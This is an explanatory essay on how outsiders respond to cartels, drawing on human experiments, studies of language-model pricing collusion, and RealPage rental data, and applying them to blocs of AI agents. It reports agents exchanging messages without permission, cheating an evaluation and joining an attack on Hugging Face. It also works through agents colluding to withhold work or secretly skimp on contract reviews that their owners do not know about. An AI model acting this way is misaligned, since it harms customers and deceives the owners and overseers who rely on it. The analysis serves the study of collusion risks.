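Identical firms have more trouble deciding who should stay out. Gomez-Martinez cites an experiment by Clemens and Rau, the first to let partial cartels form freely, in which every cartel that formed included every firm. A later experiment in Düsseldorf shows how people reject partial cartels. Four participants with identical firms first stated whether they were willing to join. Those who were willing then saw how many others were, and a cartel formed only if all of them confirmed. The computer set the outputs, so outsiders automatically responded in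 the most profitable way.

Each firm earned 64 without a cartel and 100 in a cartel of all four. Under the standard payoffs, each member of a cartel of three would earn 59 and the outsider 178. In another version, the experimenters raised the members' payoff to 70, which made a cartel of three worth forming.

With the standard payoffs, a participant who stayed out could expect the other three to give up on the cartel, since they would lose by going ahead. On average, about three of the four were willing to join. The higher payoff made staying out look more attractive, and only about two were willing. Cartels formed in 26% of periods with the standard payoffs and in 20% with the higher payoff.

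Even when three people were willing to join a cartel and would each have gained 6 (12 cents), they rejected it 56% of the time. Refusing cost the outsider 114 (EUR 2.28). In the earlier ten-firm model, a threat to end the cartel if someone stayed out was not credible, but the Düsseldorf participants often carried out such a threat, at least when it cost them this little.

When participants could chat first, cartels formed in 83% of periods under the modified payoffs, and most included all four firms. Participants told each other that they would not accept a cartel with a free-rider because that would be unfair. The figure is rough because only four groups played this version. The experiment also had no authority looking for cartels to punish.

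The abstract of *Partial Cartels and Ringleaders* (Bruttel, Rau and Werner, 2025), a newer experiment, also reports that the chance to free-ride makes individuals less willing to communicate. Yet communication happened more often overall than when a cartel needed everyone. Both can be true because a partial cartel needs fewer willing firms. For example, if each of four firms is independently willing with a probability of 70%, all four are willing only 24% of the time. If that probability falls to 60% but two firms are enough, communication takes place 82% of the time. In the experiment, high prices still depended on cartels that included every firm.

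### Coalitions that supply a public good

For sellers, a cartel's high price is a public good, because they can all benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. The two-stage procedure in the Düsseldorf experiment came from a public-goods experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, in which participants could join an organisation that made its members contribute all their money to a common project. Those who stayed out contributed whatever they liked.

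A simple version of the game has four players with 10 each. Any contribution to the project doubles, and all four players share the total equally.

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | – |

Members of a coalition of three earn more than they would without one, but the player outside it earns the most. Contributing means giving up 10 and getting back 5, so in a game played once, a player always earns more by keeping the money.

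*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in this kind of game. The model played once in a group of four and had to contribute everything or nothing. The experimenters ran each condition 100 times, so each contribution rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o contributed much less often when the prompt made it write out its reasoning step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting). It also contributed less often after being told to reconsider its decision.

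*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) makes a related claim about reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. According to its subtitle, these models "become free-riders" in public goods games.

These results bear on whether a language model would join a bloc, a group of AI agents that jointly limits its work or keeps up its price. They don't show what the model would charge if it stayed outside, because a public-goods game has no price. In a market, "greed" of the kind seen in the game can protect customers, because if models refuse to contribute to a cartel, it covers less of the market and buyers pay less.

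A single round also removes the strongest reason to cooperate, which is that others may respond later. GPT-4o's payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, whereas the Düsseldorf participants received about EUR 17 on average. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models, and the result may not hold for them because it depends so heavily on how a model reasons.

### Learning algorithms that set prices

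Much of the research on pricing algorithms uses Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a value for each price it could charge in each situation, such as each combination of prices that the sellers charged last time. After every period it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose the old value is 50, the profit is 6, the best value in the next situation is 52, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The new value is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (6 + 0.95 × 52) = 50.54. The program usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries another to learn about it.

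*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on preventing collusion between language models, cites a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues showing that Q-learning programs can end up charging more than the competitive price without communicating. Whether they do depends partly on when they move and what they can observe.

With 15 possible prices and two sellers, a program that reacts to last period's prices has a table of 3,375 values to learn. With three sellers, it has 50,625. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports two objections to treating such programs as a realistic threat: they need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them.

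The second objection is about outsiders. Suppose two programs in the earlier three-firm market have learned to charge 5, the best price if all three firms colluded, and have then stopped learning. A third seller that works out its best reply charges 3.75 and earns 28.1. The programs earn 21.9 each, less than the 22.2 they would earn under competition. The outsider's customers would also pay more than in the earlier cartel example, where the outsider charged 3.48.

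This is a calculation, not an experimental result. In simulations where every seller runs the same learning program, successful collusion includes all of them. Such simulations can show that collusion is possible without an agreement, but not how a different kind of seller would respond to it.

### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need that training, because a user can tell them in ordinary words to run a shop and earn as much as possible. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether they also collude. In their main experiments, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same market reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the prompt substantially changed how high the prices went.

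With two sellers in the market, neither could be outside a cartel. A 2024 study that *Institutional AI* took as its starting point had no outsiders either, because every firm took part in dividing the market. The language-model firms sold several goods and kept a memory of past rounds. Each concentrated on some of the goods, without exchanging messages.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises this literature for assuming that all the agents are identical or nearly identical. Real firms use different models and prompts, update them at different times and hold different data. The paper tests whether collusion survives these differences. Its agents see their own price, sales and profit each period but are not told how demand works.

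An outsider could respond to a cartel just by watching its own sales. In the three-firm market, an outsider charging 3.33 would see its sales rise from 6.67 to 7.25 units when the other two firms colluded, and it might then try a higher price. But its best price is only 3.48, which would raise its profit from 24.15 to 24.20, a gain of less than 0.2%. An agent that learns by trial and error could easily miss a gain that small. If such an experiment found no umbrella effect, the reason might be that a higher price added too little to the agent's profit.

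*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies collusion between different language models. Markets with different models resemble a partial cartel more than markets of identical copies do, but the difference alone doesn't make any of the models an outsider. If one model raises its price and another follows, the second may be pricing under the first's umbrella, or it may be tacitly colluding to avoid retaliation.

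### How to measure an AI outsider's price

An experiment can separate the two by controlling whether the cartel reacts. Odenkirchen's market is a good place to start because an outsider there has a lot to gain from raising its price, and there are human results to compare with. Language models would play the two small sellers, and simple programs would play the two large ones.

In the first condition, the programs would repeat the prices that people charged when nobody could communicate. In the second, they would charge 100 whatever the small sellers did. The difference between the language models' prices in the two conditions would be the umbrella effect. It could not come from avoiding retaliation, since the programs never retaliate. People raised their prices from about 34 to 88 against live cartels, and to about 90 against cartels that always charged 100.

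In a third condition, the programs would also start at 100, but would cut their price for several periods whenever a small seller charged less than 100. If the language models then charged 100 and accepted fewer sales, they would be coordinating with the cartel. That would lower their profits in this market, since with all four sellers at 100, each small one would sell only 30 units and earn 3,000 a period.

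This design cannot show whether an outsider would fight the cartel. A small seller in this market can supply only 50 buyers at any price, so it cannot drive the cartel's price down. The experimenter would have to give it another way to act, such as a button that reports the large sellers to an authority. Inviting the small seller into the large sellers' chat would test whether it wanted to join the cartel.

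Instructing an AI agent to maximise profit effectively tells it to free-ride on the cartel's high prices, so free-riding under that instruction would be weak evidence of what the model does by default. The experimenter could compare that instruction with a neutral one and with one that asks the model to run the business lawfully. If the average price varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15, detecting a difference of 5 between two prompts would take about 140 runs with each prompt.

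Each run should also last long enough for the outsider to notice the cartel, which took the human outsiders several periods even when the cartel's price never changed. The number of periods should be random, as it was for the humans, so that the models cannot plan for a known last round.

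## Whether AI agents outside a bloc would free-ride, join or fight

Without results from such an experiment, predictions about AI agents outside a bloc have to rely on the economics of cartels and on similar real markets. Published research on collusion among AI systems is mostly about whether they would collude at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists collusion as a separate risk from miscoordination and conflict. Research in the foundation's field, cooperative AI, is mainly about helping AI systems cooperate, and collusion is a form of cooperation that harms others.

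The researcher Eric Drexler is more optimistic. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested AI far more capable than people. He argues that collusion is easy to avoid among AI systems that only answer questions. He is writing about systems that people would consult on important problems, including AI safety, but his question also applies to sellers. For sellers, the answer depends partly on outsiders, because a bloc loses if others can take over all the work it withholds.

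### Landlords who do not use the software

The nearest real case is the American rental market, where many landlords use the same pricing software and others set rents themselves. The main provider, RealPage, uses data from many landlords to recommend a rent for each flat, and managers reportedly accept 80–90% of its recommendations. If its recommendations maximise its users' joint profit, those users resemble a partial cartel, even if they never agreed to collude.

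Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested this with data on about 37,000 apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019, a quarter of which used pricing software by 2019. They estimated how renters choose between buildings, then calculated each building's markup under two assumptions: that it maximised its own profit, or that users of the same software maximised their joint profit. The two assumptions imply different costs. The better assumption is the one whose implied costs are less related to factors that should affect only the markup, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby.

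Between 2009 and 2017, the data favoured a model in which users of each of the two main programs maximised their joint profit. Joint pricing added about $25 a month to the rent of each flat in 2019. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Calder-Wang and Kim give a figure of $53, which assumes that RealPage, which bought the other program in 2017, eventually priced for all its users together. They do not claim that the landlords broke the law, and they found that landlords using the software cut rents faster than others did in the 2008–2010 recession.

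The US president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and the 2023 total at $3.8 billion in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). The $70 estimate is less reliable than the $25 one because the Council assumed that users' rents were coordinated and relied on averages for whole metropolitan areas.

None of these figures includes the rents of non-users. The Council expects that non-users raised their rents too, and by more where housing is scarce, so it calls $3.8 billion a lower bound. Calder-Wang and Kim expect the same, but they did not estimate the increase because they had no model of how non-users would set rents if the software's users competed.

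Even a small effect on non-users' rents could matter because there are so many non-users. About 4.2 million of the 40.5 million rented homes in American metropolitan areas use RealPage's software. If rent on each of the other homes rose by $2 a month, their tenants would overpay by about $870 million a year. Tenants in the homes that use the software overpay by $25 a month, or about $1.26 billion a year.

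One result suggests that non-users did not take full advantage of the higher rents around them. Calder-Wang and Kim compared non-users' markups with their estimates of the most profitable markups, given everyone's actual rents. Non-users charged about 1.5 times the most profitable markup in 2009–2011, but only 0.79 times in 2012–2015 and 0.71 times in 2016–2019. At that last ratio, a non-user whose most profitable markup was $500 would have charged about $355. The estimate does not show what rents would have been without the software, so non-users may still have charged more because of it.

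An earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* reports that average rents during economic recoveries were higher in markets where more buildings used the pricing software. That would fit an umbrella effect, but the users' own higher rents could explain the whole difference.

Lawsuits over the software have not resolved the question. Class actions began in October 2022, and the Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the suit in January 2025. The department reached proposed settlements with Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, in August 2025 and with RealPage that November. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' non-public data when the software runs and remove features that limit rent reductions. State lawsuits and cases against other software companies were continuing in February 2026. The settlement terms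 concern the software and its users, and Calder-Wang and Kim mention no finding about non-users' rents in their account of the litigation. If a court found that the users had formed a cartel, a non-user's tenant could try to sue as an umbrella purchaser.

### When outsiders can be copied

Calder-Wang and Kim's sample was about 95% occupied on average, so landlords who did not use the software had few empty flats for tenants leaving those who did. An AI agent, unlike a building, can be copied in the time it takes to start another one, if somebody has the computing power to run it.

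Suppose AI agents review contracts, each review uses computing power worth 6, and buyers want 140 − 4*p* reviews a day at price *p*. If computing power is plentiful and many companies run agents, competition brings the price down to 6, and buyers want 116 reviews. Now suppose the agents doing 70 of these reviews form a bloc and cut their work to 50. The companies outside the bloc start enough copies of their agents to do the missing 20 at the same cost, so the price stays at 6. If the bloc instead tried to keep doing 70 reviews at a price of 8, it would lose its customers.

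There is no umbrella effect, as in the earlier models where price-taking outsiders have constant costs and spare capacity. The outsiders get more work but no more profit per review.

Competition from agents outside the bloc may not push prices down to cost. If the bloc includes every agent running the only model that can do the work, no outsider can compete. A client that takes a month to vet a new agent may keep paying the bloc's price for that month. And if one company owned all the agents outside the bloc, it would have no other outsiders to compete with on price.

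### When computing power is scarce

Now suppose there is only enough computing power for 100 reviews a day, and buyers compete for them at a price of 10. Sellers have rented their computing power in advance for 6 per review. Those who will form the bloc have enough for 60 reviews, and the outsiders have enough for 40. The bloc does best by cutting its work to 50 reviews and leaving the rest of its capacity idle. The price rises to 12.50, and the outsiders, already at full capacity, cannot replace the missing reviews.

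| | Price | Bloc's agents earn | Outsiders earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 10.00 | 240 | 160 |
| Bloc cuts its work and keeps the idle computing power | 12.50 | 265 | 260 |
| Bloc cuts its work and outsiders rent the idle computing power | 10.00 | 200 | 200 |
| Everyone joins, with profit shared by capacity | 17.50 | 375 | 250 |

The bloc gains 25 a day from its restraint and the outsiders gain 100, so the outsiders have good reason to leave the bloc alone. The outsiders gain only because the bloc keeps its unused computing power. If the bloc gave up the computing power needed for 10 reviews, outsiders could rent it and do the missing work, and the price would fall back to 10. The bloc would earn less than before it formed. Scarce computing power therefore protects a bloc only if the bloc can keep others from using what it leaves idle, for example by working slowly on machines it has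 already rented.

The outsiders' gain may also be short-lived. When their contracts end, the owner of the data centre could charge them up to 12.50 for the computing power each review needs. Their customers would still overpay, but the extra money would go to the owner, who would then have a stake in the bloc's survival while the outsiders would not.

### When outsiders would join

If one company controls all the agents outside the bloc, it earns 260 by staying out and 250 by joining on equal terms. It would gain by joining for a slightly larger share, such as 45% of the full bloc's profit of 625. It would then earn 281, and the original members would earn 344, up from 265 without it.

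Small outsiders are harder to recruit. Suppose 40 separate companies each run one agent that can do one review a day. Each earns 6.50 while the bloc holds the price at 12.50. If one of them joined, the price would rise by only about 0.13, and the company would earn only about 4.45 because members leave about a sixth of their capacity idle.

Joining is therefore more likely when a few sellers set the prices, and the number of agents matters much less than the number of companies controlling them. A thousand agents count as one seller if one company decides what they all charge. Shared software can have a similar effect even when the companies are separate, as in rental housing. American antitrust authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so 100 equal firms score 100 and a single firm scores 10,000. Every metropolitan area in Calder-Wang and Kim's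 demand estimates scored below 80 when buildings were grouped by owner, but Seattle scored nearly 3,000 when they were grouped by the software that set their rents.

Landlords joined this arrangement by buying software, which they may have done for other reasons. All of the top 20 management companies in 2019 used it, as Bos and Harrington's model of unequal firms would predict, but large companies may also find it easier to pay for and install. Harrington has argued that a software provider should recommend competitive prices because higher ones could put off new customers. A landlord would prefer to stay outside and benefit from the users' high rents. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices rise as more landlords join, which may help the provider keep its existing customers. RealPage's renewal rate was about 96.5% in 2019, but customers may also have stayed because replacing the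 software is a lot of trouble.

In the experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants set prices in a repeated game and could hand the decision to an algorithm that could already keep prices high and that opponents could not exploit. Fewer of them used it as the game went on, and collusion did not take hold. Possible explanations in the paper include distrust of algorithms, strategic undercutting and spite. AI agents might not share these motives, so they might be easier to recruit into a bloc than people.

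Agents that run on the same model might also reason alike. In the ten-firm market, a firm earned 163.6 if all ten colluded, 261.2 if it alone left and 50 if everyone left. Suppose an agent running one of these firms treats its own decision as evidence of what its copies running the other nine will decide. It would stay if it thought there was more than a 46% chance that the others would all leave when it did, and that otherwise they would all stay. Most economic models leave out this reason to join because they assume that one firm's choice is no evidence of what the others will choose.

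In rental data, Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing among landlords who used the same pricing program, but no significant evidence of it between users of different programs. This fits the idea that a shared system matters. However, the pattern may have arisen because each program calculated prices for its own users, rather than because the landlords reasoned alike.

Similar AI agents have joined each other's projects even with no price to raise. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been exchanging messages without permission during a test took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board. Many of the rest were active at other times, and some declined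 on ethical grounds, though such qualms "very rarely limited their behavior", as SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) quotes the report. The agents were trying to cheat on the same test and nearly all those in the attack ran one model, so the case is better evidence about similar agents with a common goal than about competing sellers.

If copies of a model think alike, they may all refuse to join the bloc just as easily as they may all agree to. They also work for different owners, and an agent told to earn as much as possible for its owner may leave the bloc even if its copies would then leave too.

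### When outsiders would fight

Like the outsiders in Bos and Harrington's model, an outsider in the scarce-computing example already sells all it can, so it cannot end the bloc by cutting its price. It could report the bloc to the authorities, to customers or to the owners of the bloc's agents, who may not know that their agents are holding back work. But the outsiders would then lose their extra 100 a day, so if the bloc would otherwise have lasted another 30 days, they would want at least 3,000 to report it.

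That calculation applies to whoever keeps the money. If the owner keeps all of it, the agent loses nothing by reporting the bloc, and what it does depends on its training and instructions. The owner still has a reason to tell it to stay quiet. So an agent that earns nothing itself is more likely to fight the bloc, but only if its owner hasn't forbidden it.

Some owners would want the bloc to end. At the higher price, a company that sells 5 reviews a day and buys 20 earns 12.50 more a day from its sales but pays 50 more for its purchases. Such companies may be common in markets for AI work, because a company that sells one kind of agent work can easily buy another.

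Agents can also fight a bloc because they are instructed to. An owner or a regulator could tell them to compete on price and to report any invitation to hold back work. Reporting is more useful than price competition against a bloc protected by scarce computing power, since the outsiders are then too small to bring the price down. Reports are also more likely to be accurate if they concern an invitation to join, because an agent that sees only its competitors' high prices cannot tell a bloc from an ordinary shortage.

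The chance that at least one outsider reports a bloc depends heavily on how independently the agents decide. Suppose a bloc invites 20 outsiders and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 64%. If all 20 run on the same model and always make the same choice, it is 5%. An authority that relied on agents to report collusion would therefore want the outsiders to run on different models with different instructions. This variety would also make it harder for the agents to form a bloc by relying on their similar reasoning.

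### Where the economics may not apply

These predictions assume that outsiders, or their owners, work out the most profitable response. The non-users in Calder-Wang and Kim's study apparently did not, though many were professional landlords. AI agents may also price too high or too low.

In the three-firm market from earlier, a firm that raises its price by 1 loses 2 sales if its rivals keep their prices the same, but only 1 if they both raise theirs by 1 too. If the firms' agents all test new prices at the same times, moving them up and down together, each sees its sales fall by 1 for every price increase of 1. Each concludes that its best price is 5, which is what a cartel of all three would charge, compared with 3.33 under competition. The agents reach this price without agreeing to anything or benefiting from anyone's restraint.

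A high price alone does not show that an outsider is free-riding. Calder-Wang and Kim list badly estimated demand among the possible causes of the high rents they found. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies algorithms that estimate demand with the wrong model and then choose the price that looks best. It uses Calder-Wang and Kim's rental demand model as one of its tests.

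The predictions also depend on the bloc's restraint sending customers elsewhere. If the agents in a bloc refuse a kind of work, their customers look for others to do it, and outsiders who accept it can charge more, just as they do under a cartel. But customers may not notice other kinds of restraint. Suppose the bloc's agents agree to read only half of each contract, which cuts their computing cost per review from 6 to 3. If clients cannot tell the difference, none of them switch and the price stays at 10. The bloc's agents now earn 7 per review, while an outsider that reads the whole contract still earns 4.

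The outsider gains nothing by leaving this bloc alone. It could copy the practice and earn 7 too, without joining or even knowing about the agreement. Or it could expose the bloc, because clients who learned of the practice would probably pay more for a full reading. When computing power is scarce, an outsider may therefore protect a bloc that raises prices but report one that secretly lowers quality.
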